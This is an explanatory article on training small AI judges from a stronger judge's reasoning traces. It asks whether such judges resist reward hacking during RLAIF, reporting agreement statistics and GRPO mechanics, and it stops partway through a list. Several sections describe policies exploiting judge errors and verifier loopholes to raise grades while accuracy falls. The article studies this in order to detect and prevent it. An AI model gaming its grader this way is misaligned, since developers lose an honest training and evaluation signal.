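# Training AI judges on a stronger judge's reasoning traces, and whether it stops policies from exploiting them

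## What is an AI judge, and what does it mean for a policy to exploit one?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks and to train models, with the judge's grade as the reward. Researchers call this training reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and call the model being trained the policy. Every judge makes some mistakes, and a policy trained against one for many steps tends to find them. The policy exploits the judge when it uses these mistakes to get high grades for poor answers.

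### Why anyone uses a judge

Some tasks need no judge because a simple rule can check the answer. A calculator can check a sum, and a compiler can check whether a program builds. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that recent gains in maths and code rest on deterministic checks like these. Other tasks have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of summarising a long document, answering an open-ended research question and weighing a trade-off between values. Humans can grade these tasks, but they are slow and expensive. Judges also help when an answer key exists but a simple rule cannot match free-form answers against it. A judge that only decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier.

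Judges grade in two formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one output and returns a number, such as an integer from 0 to 9. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that pairwise verdicts are harder to use as rewards because they are relative. Pairwise comparison can also require many more verdicts, since eight outputs form 28 pairs but need only eight pointwise scores.

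A pointwise grade can also come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns. A rubric might list two desired properties, with weights 3 and 2, and one undesired property, with weight 1. An output that has only the first desired property also earns the weight for avoiding the undesired one, so its reward is (3 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The policy still depends on the judge, since *Judging the Judges* got a different policy when it changed the judge and kept the rubric fixed.

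Judges also differ in whether they reason before the verdict. A reasoning judge first writes out its evaluation step by step, and this text is its reasoning trace. A non-reasoning judge outputs the verdict directly. A judge's speed matters because it must grade every output that the policy produces in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge of 1.7 billion parameters with a generative judge of 8 billion. The larger judge took 10.7 times as much judging time, and the policy trained with it finished with a lower rubric score (0.594 against 0.643). Small judges are therefore of interest, provided that they grade well enough.

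### How a grade becomes a training signal

Much of the work on judges trains policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. In each step, the policy writes several outputs for a prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, often eight in experiments with judges), and the judge grades each one. The algorithm converts the grades into advantages, then adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The adjusted policy writes the outputs for the next step.

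The advantage of an output is its reward relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge gives four outputs the grades 4, 5, 5 and 8. Their mean is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Every token of an output receives that output's advantage. The advantages depend only on how the grades compare with each other, so adding one point to all four would change nothing. Training also makes the two outputs with grade 5 less likely, even if they are decent answers.

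When the verifier returns 1 or 0, the formula gives accepted outputs a larger advantage the rarer they are. If the verifier accepts one output out of eight, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the accepted output gets an advantage of +2.65. If it accepts six of the eight, each accepted output gets only +0.58. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the policy strongly. This is desirable when the answer is correct, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake gets the same advantage. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this effect in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using a small policy that they had first fine-tuned to occasionally produce various kinds of empty answer. Exploitation began in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones.

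(The figures above use the population form of the standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out in full. Lyu and colleagues use the sample form, which would turn 2.65 into 2.47. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice, and adds a small constant to the denominator in case all grades in a group are equal. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to the division itself, because it gives questions of different difficulty different weight.)

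Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to train a language model. The model learns to reproduce given texts token by token. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one general formula, in which each method raises or lowers the probability of texts in proportion to a coefficient. SFT uses texts from a fixed dataset and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses texts that the policy generates and a coefficient that depends on their grades. Distilling a judge means using SFT to train a smaller judge, the student, to reproduce the reasoning traces and verdicts of a stronger judge, the teacher.

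A distilled judge learns from a fixed set of outputs, but the policy it later grades keeps shifting towards whatever earns high grades. The judge soon has to grade outputs unlike any it learned from.

### What exploitation looks like

A policy exploits its judge when it learns to get higher scores without improving at what the scores are meant to measure. This is usually called reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, and the result can look ordinary.

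Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school word problems. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution derived all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge of 7 billion parameters, among the strongest in the experiment, received the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It scored the solution at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

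These errors add up over a training run. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% within 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang also ran a control that based the reward on the true answers. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, whereas no pairing of policy and judge had gained more than 4 on average. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the true answers, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence that the judge was at fault. However, its steep decline under the weakest judges does seem to be due to the judges, because no such decline occurred with the true reward.

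### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Wang could measure accuracy because word problems have answers. Where there is no answer key, an experimenter needs a substitute for the truth, and the standard solution comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper used reward models, which are language models that return a single number instead of text. Reward models served as judges before general language models took over that role.

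Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels to serve as proxies for the gold model. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They also scored the results with the gold model, but did not use those scores in the optimisation.

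At first both scores rise. Later the proxy score goes on rising while the gold score levels off and falls, a pattern that the paper calls overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning the gold score R roughly follows

R = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have drifted from where they started. The coefficient α stands for the early gain and β for the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so they tolerated more optimisation before the gold score turned down.

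Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's random errors, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score does. Under the paper's simple noise model, this slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to the policy drifting outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

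A later study supports the early part of the law. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to measure how much additional data helps. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More labels therefore increase the attainable gain very slowly, since √log M grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training to future work.

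Not every run shows the initial rise in accuracy. Wang's policies hardly improved before they started exploiting their judges' errors, so he distinguishes his result from overoptimisation. But Kenton and colleagues, who trained a much stronger policy against a weaker judge on competition-style maths, saw accuracy climb to a peak and then decline while the reward kept growing. They point out that without an answer key, nobody can tell where the peak was and stop training there.

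Later studies have adopted the gold-and-proxy method. For example, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reasoning judges. In such studies, the gold-standard judge is the teacher and the distilled judge is the proxy.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Papers that call a judge robust may have any of four results in mind:

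1. The judge agrees with its teacher on a fixed set of outputs that nobody has optimised against it. This is static agreement.
2. The judge rejects a fixed list of known exploits.
3. A policy optimised against the judge still scores well with the teacher.
4. A policy optimised against the judge gives better answers.

The results are easy to confuse because the early ones take little work to obtain and seem to be evidence for the later ones. That evidence can be weak. Suppose that a judge matches its teacher on 980 of 1,000 fixed answers, a static agreement of 98%, and that in all 20 errors it accepts an odd kind of answer that the teacher rejects. The untrained policy writes such an answer once in 500 attempts. Eventually it writes one on a hard problem where the other seven answers in the group fail, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes such answers a little more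 common, so the next one appears sooner. After enough steps, most of the policy's answers may be of this kind, and the judge is wrong on all of them, even though its weights haven't changed.

Real judges behave this way too. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against a fine-tuned verifier and against the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned verifier had the higher static accuracy (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in one.

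A judge that agrees with human labels on one fixed dataset may not agree with them on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge whose developers tuned its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of the data. On the full set, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in frontier models' verdicts on fine-grained criteria.

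A list of known exploits covers only those somebody has already thought of. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one loophole with a fixed rule, and each time the policy exploited another. Wang's mistaken sum would be hard to list because it contains no telltale phrase or format. It is a plausible solution with an error in the last line.

The gap between the teacher's score and the quality of the answers is the hardest to detect within an experiment. Gao and colleagues name it as the main limitation of their design, because the gold model's labels can differ from what people want and the experiment cannot measure the difference. If a policy exploits a weakness that the teacher shares with its student, both scores rise and the policy looks successful. In maths an answer key exposes this, which is why Kenton and colleagues chose maths and kept the key out of the judge's reward.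 Creative writing has no answer key, so the teacher's score may be an experiment's only measure of success.

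## How is a judge trained on another judge's reasoning traces?

Liu and colleagues first train their reasoning judges by distillation from a teacher judge, then by reinforcement learning that rewards them for giving scores close to the teacher's.

### Collecting the traces

The examples are built from the preference data of Tulu 3, an open project for training chat models. Each entry has one prompt and two answers. To train a judge that would generalise, Liu and colleagues used only entries whose answers came from a pool of different language models, and left out those with answers from the model Tulu 3 was training. The teacher grades each answer separately, so 100,000 entries gave about 164,000 examples after filtering.

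The teacher is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, set to high reasoning effort. It scores each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, under instructions that emphasize precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The instructions also include a rule against answers designed to win a high score, because policies in preliminary runs had produced such answers. The student therefore learns from reasoning that was generated with this rule in place. The teacher runs at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token, and the student trains on one reasoning trace per answer.

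The students are models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters from Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family. The non-reasoning judges go up to 14 billion because they take less compute to train and run. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the same starting model can become either kind of judge. The researchers avoided using a large Qwen3 model as the teacher because a teacher from the students' own family might have biased the comparison.

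### Copying the trace

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Let x be the grading instructions, the prompt and the answer, and let y be the teacher's trace followed by its score. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all tokens of y. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, use the same formula for a judge that compares two answers. Each token adds a penalty that depends on how probable the student found it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30.

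A non-reasoning judge learns from the score alone, so its loss is just −log p(score | x). The loss of a reasoning judge contains a similar term, but with the trace as an additional input:

L = − log p(trace | x) − log p(score | x, trace)

The distilled 8-billion-parameter judge writes traces of 982 tokens on average, while the score is a single digit, so about 99.9% of the terms in the loss come from the trace. The score is also easy to predict, because it often appears in the trace before the final line.

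A student judge trained only on scores can use any feature of an answer that happens to predict them, such as its length. Traces provide much richer supervision because the student also has to predict which features the teacher's reasoning will mention and how much weight it will give them. However, the loss weights every token equally, so the student can reduce it considerably by imitating the teacher's phrasing, even if its scores are still wrong.

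Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges with two or three passes over the data and the non-reasoning judges with one or two. Only the reasoning judges then had a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. Any difference in performance between the two kinds of judge could therefore come from the reinforcement learning as well as from the traces.

Another problem with supervised fine-tuning is that the student learns to predict each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. A small mistake can then lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. This may be why 5–10% of the distilled judges' outputs were malformed. Some repeated the same tokens and others never stopped.

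### Rewarding closeness to the teacher's score

The second stage uses GRPO, with the judge now in the role of the policy. It writes eight evaluations of the same answer, and each one earns

reward = (81 − (predicted score − teacher's score)²) / 81

or −1 if it contains no valid score. The number 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². If the teacher gave 7 and the student predicts 5, the squared error is 4 and the reward is 77/81, or 0.95. An exact match earns 1, and the worst valid prediction earns 0. The trace affects the reward only through the score it leads to.

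In practice, this stage mainly fixed formatting. Malformed outputs fell to less than 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this. The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests one reason. Suppose the teacher gives a score of 7 and the student writes eight evaluations, of which four give 7, two give 6, one gives 5, and one is malformed and gives no score. The malformed evaluation gets an advantage of −2.65 and all the others get a positive one, including the 5 (+0.32, against +0.39 for an exact match), so training makes the mistaken 5 more likely. If the eighth evaluation also gives 7, the 5 gets −2.50 instead. When 5–10% of outputs are malformed, 34–57% of groups contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Much of the training signal is therefore about formatting until these errors are fixed.

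Training the judge took a lot of compute. By the researchers' figures, two or three passes of supervised fine-tuning took roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and the 100 to 200 steps of GRPO took 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours.

*RM-R1* reports a different result. Chen, Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting and found that it made no significant difference, because their distilled judges already formatted their outputs properly. Reinforcement learning still raised their largest judge's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 79.2% to 81.2%. They had distilled on fewer than 9,000 examples, in a single pass, and then used 64,000 for reinforcement learning, so their judge may have had more left to learn after distillation.

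Liu and colleagues also trained judges to write shorter traces by setting the teacher to medium or low reasoning effort. They kept only examples on which the teacher reached the same decision as at high effort, which left about 165,000 at medium effort and 125,000 at low effort. The resulting judges' traces averaged 200 and 43 tokens, respectively. Another variant gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric that the teacher had written for each prompt, but no examples of the rubric being applied to an answer.

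### From score probabilities to a reward

A finished judge could simply report its score as the reward. But with only ten possible scores, many of the eight outputs in a policy's group will tie, and if all eight tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore use the expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s), for s from 0 to 9

Here p(s) is the probability the judge gives score s, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 7.4. It gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 6.6. Both would receive a 7 if the judge reported only its most probable score. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also uses a judge's probability as the reward,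 for stability, but that judge trains alongside the policy and has no teacher.

The finer scale has a drawback because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's grades, which enlarges small differences. Four outputs graded 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 get the same advantages as four graded 3, 3, 3 and 9, so the policy learns from the 0.1-point difference even if it is noise.

For a reasoning judge, the probabilities also depend on the trace it has just written. If the judge has already settled on a 7 in the trace, nearly all the probability will be on 7 and the expected score adds little. In a second trace for the same answer, it might settle on a 6. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, deal with this variation by sampling several evaluations from their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, and adding up the scores. With 32 samples on a scale from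 1 to 10, the total can range from 32 to 320, but the judge has to write 32 traces for every answer.

Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge in the same two stages, with a GRPO reward of 1 for agreeing with the teacher, 0 for disagreeing and −1 for an invalid verdict. When this judge grades a policy, the reward for each output is the share of the other outputs in its group that it beats. Training a policy with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

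### Other recipes

Researchers were training judges on a stronger model's text before reasoning models existed. Prometheus (2023), for example, learned from feedback and scores written by GPT-4. Newer methods differ mainly in where the traces come from and what counts as the right verdict. Liu and colleagues take both from the teacher, so its traces are correct by definition. Other methods take the traces and the right verdicts from different sources.

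*RM-R1* takes its verdicts from existing preference datasets and uses stronger models only to explain them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first set of traces. About 25% of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on difficult chat prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues gave each of these traces to OpenAI's o3, together with the right verdict, and had it write a corrected trace. The student learned to sort each task into one of two types. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric before comparing the answers, and for a reasoning task, it first solves the problem itself. In later reinforcement learning, the student received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

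The verdicts in a dataset can mislead a judge too. In about 30% of one dataset, the rejected answers always contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and the accepted answers never did. A judge could have learned to look for the marker instead of assessing the answer's quality, so Chen, Li and colleagues removed that part of the data.

A judge can also learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained on scores that GPT-4 had given to pairs of answers, without any traces. Their reward adds up several parts:

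- **Format:** 1 point for a well-formed output, and a deduction of 0.5 or 1 for a malformed one.
- **Order:** 2 points for agreeing with GPT-4 on which answer is better or that they tie, and −1.5 otherwise.
- **Closeness:** 1 point if both scores match exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

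If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 5 and the judge gives 7 and 5, the judge's reward is 1 + 2 + 0.6, or 3.6 of a possible 4.2. If the judge reversed the order of the scores, its reward would be −0.5. *JURIST* (2026) also trains small judges without labelled traces, rewarding them for choosing correctly between candidate programs.

Chen, Li and colleagues found training less stable without distillation. Without it, their 14-billion-parameter judge gradually learned to write longer traces, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When they distilled first, the reward rose smoothly.

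*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does without a teacher's verdicts as well. It trains the judge by reinforcement learning, although Liu and colleagues class the method as self-improvement. The training data are 22,000 pairs of answers, made in a way that establishes which answer is better. For 17,000 ordinary chat prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, which gave a worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. In one version of the training, the judge is rewarded only if it picks the better answer in both orders, because pairwise judges often change their verdict when the answers swap places. The same pairs can train a pointwise judge, which is rewarded when it scores the better answer higher.

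| Judge | Traces it copies | Right verdict | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled judge of Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | Closeness to the teacher's score |
| RM-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with corrections by o3 | Preference datasets | 1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Pretrained judges, filtered by verdict | Preference datasets | 1 if right, −1 if wrong |
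| JudgeLRM | None | GPT-4's scores | Points for format, order, closeness and confidence |
| J1 | None | Known from how the pair was made | 1 if right, or if right in both orders |

In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher generates the traces, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore trains on the same kind of text it produces in use. However, the teacher has to run throughout training, and its token probabilities must be available. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 do not.

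### Filtering traces by their verdict

When the right verdict is known, a developer can sample many traces and keep only those that reach it. Liu, Wang and colleagues began training DeepSeek-GRM this way. They sampled several evaluations of each example from pretrained judges, discarded those with the wrong verdict, and dropped examples as too easy if every sample was right. When the judges rarely reached the right verdict on an example, the researchers also sampled evaluations with that verdict in the prompt. These hinted traces sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The corrected traces in *RM-R1* could have the same problem, because o3 also had the verdict before it wrote them.

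Even without hints, a right verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the filter keeps half of its guesses. A judge that isn't guessing can also give doubtful reasons. In an example from *RM-R1*, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The distilled judge picks the preferred answer and criticises the other for including vision loss, on the grounds that it isn't typical. But vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease. A filter that checked only the verdict would have kept this trace.

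Several papers therefore assess the reasoning as well. In *R-Align* (2026), the judge earns a reward only if its verdict is right and a second model approves its rationale. *Judging the Justification* (2026) samples several evaluations that share the same right verdict, ranks them by the quality of their justification, and trains the judge to prefer the better ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns the rationales in an existing dataset into checklists and rewards the judge for covering the same points. It also describes how a judge trained without a reward for the verdict itself can write good reasoning and then give a verdict that contradicts it.

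These methods make judge training depend on another grader or on good rationales. Training directly on a teacher's traces remains common. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, for instance, uses distillation to train two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one to write rubrics and one to judge with them. The judge can run short programs to check an answer before giving its verdict.

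### Access to the traces

Distillation requires a teacher whose reasoning traces the developer can read. Many commercial reasoning models provide only a summary of their reasoning or the final answer. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its traces are readable.

Developers commonly get around this in two ways. They can ask for the evaluation as part of the visible answer, as *RM-R1* does with a prompt that requires a rubric and a written comparison. Or they can supply the right answer and ask for an explanation. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which isn't about judges, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write short summaries of the reasoning behind known answers, and obtained usable ones for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. Because the model was given the answer, its summary may differ from how it would have reached that answer itself.

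The developer also needs permission to train on the text. The gpt-oss-120b licence allows this. Commercial providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, and it isn't always clear whether a small in-house judge would count as one.

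## Does copying the traces make a judge grade better?

On a fixed set of answers, a judge trained to copy its teacher's traces agrees with the teacher slightly more than one that was not. But most of the improvement in this agreement comes from learning the teacher's verdicts, which a judge can do without traces.

### Measuring agreement

Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 held-out examples from the same data mixture as the training set. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for comparing raters:

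alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from both judges' scores combined. Suppose the teacher scores three answers 2, 5 and 8, and the student scores them 3, 5 and 8. The observed disagreement is 0.33, the expected disagreement is 12.33, and alpha is 0.97. A student that gave every answer a 5 would never be more than three points off, but its alpha would be only 0.17.

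Liu and colleagues multiply alpha by 100, so a reported 89 means an alpha of 0.89, not that 89% of the scores match. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, this alpha corresponds to a typical error of about 1.2 points on the scale from 0 to 9.

| Judge | Parameters | Alpha × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, before fine-tuning | 14 billion | 41.73 |
| The same, with the teacher's rubrics | 14 billion | 60.90 |
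| Non-reasoning, fine-tuned on scores | 14 billion | 87.82 |
| The same, with the teacher's rubrics | 14 billion | 89.72 |
| RL-only | 4 billion | 85.10 |
| Distilled, then RL | 4 billion | 85.94 |
| RL-only | 8 billion | 85.99 |
| Distilled from low-effort traces (43 tokens) | 8 billion | 79.88 |
| Distilled from medium-effort traces (200 tokens) | 8 billion | 85.99 |
| Distilled from high-effort traces (982 tokens) | 8 billion | 89.34 |

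### How much the verdicts explain

The non-reasoning judge rose from 41.73 to 87.82 without training on any traces. It scored within two points of the best distilled judge and above the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, although those two had very different effects on the policies trained against them.

Part of this jump may come from learning how the teacher uses the scale. A judge that scored every answer exactly 2 points higher than the teacher would rank the answers identically, but its alpha would be only about 72 (again with a standard deviation of 2.5). Fine-tuning on scores easily corrects such a shift, but the correction would not change GRPO's advantages.

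Comparison with the RL-only judges shows more directly what the traces add, because those judges reason before the verdict and learn from the teacher's scores but never see its reasoning. Distillation improved on them by 0.84 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.35 points at 8 billion. The smaller gain is hard to interpret because, with 738 examples, a single answer that the teacher scores 0 and the student scores 9 lowers alpha by about 0.9 points. The larger gain removes about a quarter of the remaining disagreement, but Liu and colleagues give one figure per judge and no margins of error.

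Short traces did not help. The judge distilled from medium-effort traces only matched the RL-only judge of the same size, and the one distilled from low-effort traces did six points worse. Filtering for matching decisions also left the low-effort judge with fewer training examples, and probably fewer hard ones.

Rubrics improved the non-reasoning judge by 19 points before fine-tuning but by only about 2 points afterwards, apparently because fine-tuning on scores had already taught it most of what the rubrics contain. With both rubrics and fine-tuning, it reached 89.72, slightly above the best distilled judge.

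The results for the pairwise judges, all with 8 billion parameters, are more favourable to reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the teacher on 79.8% of pairs without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After fine-tuning, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone therefore raised agreement more than reasoning alone did, but the gap between the two modes hardly narrowed, and the fine-tuned judge that reasoned disagreed with the teacher about half as often as the one that didn't. Liu and colleagues did not report a pairwise judge trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the traces, the reinforcement learning and the act of reasoning could each have contributed to that advantage.

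### Accuracy on outside benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested their pairwise RM-R1 judges on less familiar data, using three public benchmarks with their own labels. They also left out parts of the training to see what each contributed.

On RewardBench, RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter starting model picked the better answer 85.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, and adding the full RM-R1 prompt, with its rubrics and worked solutions, raised it to 90.8%. Distilling before reinforcement learning added only another 0.6 points, for 91.4%. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 96.3% to 95.2% with distillation, although Chen and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement across the board. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning with the full prompt had lowered accuracy from the starting model's 95.8% to 92.3%, and distillation brought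 it back to 95.3%.

The traces made more difference on RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios. Chen and colleagues trained one judge on the verdicts of about 9,000 examples and another on the traces and verdicts of the same examples, without reinforcement learning in either case:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 examples | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
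| Traces and verdicts, 9,000 examples | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Verdicts only, full data (about 72,000 examples) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Traces first, then verdicts only on the full data | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Traces first, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

On RMB, a judge trained on verdicts alone did not match one trained on traces, even with eight times as many verdicts. A judge trained on traces also lost its advantage there after further training taught it to give the verdict directly. The benefit therefore seems to depend on writing out the evaluation while grading. If the traces had only taught the judge facts about good answers, it should have kept more of its advantage.

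This is the best evidence here that traces help a judge generalise, although it comes from one family of models and a few benchmarks. A judge that has learned from written evaluations can still fail on unfamiliar cases. In the same comparison, a later version of Prometheus, the family of judges trained on GPT-4's feedback, got 93.0% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs right but only 47.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that wasn't specially trained as a judge got 48.5% of the hard pairs right.

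### When reasoning helps a judge

If much of the benefit comes from reasoning itself, a judge might get that benefit without copying another judge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models that had not been trained as judges. The models compared pairs of answers with their reasoning mode on or off. Even with it off, they wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the test compared long reasoning with short reasoning.

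| Parameters | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% |

With reasoning, the two larger models used about 6 times as many tokens, and the smallest used 19 times as many. Reasoning improved accuracy most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

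Individual cases suggest why. One problem required counting how often 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had missed the second 7 in 49. With reasoning, it did the calculation and found the error. In another case, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly in both modes, so the reasoning was wasted. Reasoning can also mislead the judge by bringing in irrelevant considerations, as it did on a medical question the judge had got right without it.

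Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small router to decide when the judge should reason. On data like its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning, at about half the cost. It could exceed that accuracy only because reasoning makes some verdicts worse. The judge itself could not serve as the router, because it answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked whether it needed to reason.

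These results make an average such as Liu and colleagues' alpha harder to interpret. Their test set mixes many kinds of instruction, and traces may help a lot on those that give the judge something to verify and very little on the rest. Creative writing has few calculations to check, and none of the three benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used has a category for it.

Traces from general problem solving can also improve a judge. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Without any training as a judge, the distilled version was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the Instruct model. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the traces may not explain the whole gap.

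Chen and colleagues found something similar after reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, their judge built on an R1-distilled model averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks without copying any judging traces, while the judge that had copied them averaged 81.2%. The R1-distilled judge was better on RM-Bench, the most reasoning-heavy of the three, and worse on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, it averaged only 69.2%, compared with 73.9% for the judge that had copied traces. Copying judging traces also took far less data, with fewer than 9,000 traces compared with the roughly 800,000 examples used to train the R1-distilled models.

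### Learning to evaluate or to write like an evaluator

The results on trace length are some evidence that students learn to evaluate, rather than just to write convincing evaluations. Longer traces gave closer agreement even when the teacher's decisions were matched, and another 800 tokens would be unlikely to help if students copied only the tone of an evaluation. But a trace can help a model reach the right verdict and still contain many false statements.

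In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this combination in a distilled model. They studied medical question answering, not judging, but their student model was Qwen3-8B, the same model that Liu and colleagues turned into a judge. It learned from DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. On 1,273 test questions, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts from 74.7% to 84.4%.

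The researchers then had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check the steps in the student's reasoning. They gave it the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and fluency. Excluding steps it was unsure about, Kimi-K2.6 marked 30.6% of the student's steps as wrong before distillation and 50.3% after. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%.

Because a language model did the checking, it might simply have disliked the distilled model's style. Jiang and colleagues tested this in several ways:

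- **Other checkers:** The error rate rose under every model and prompt they tried, by 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points.
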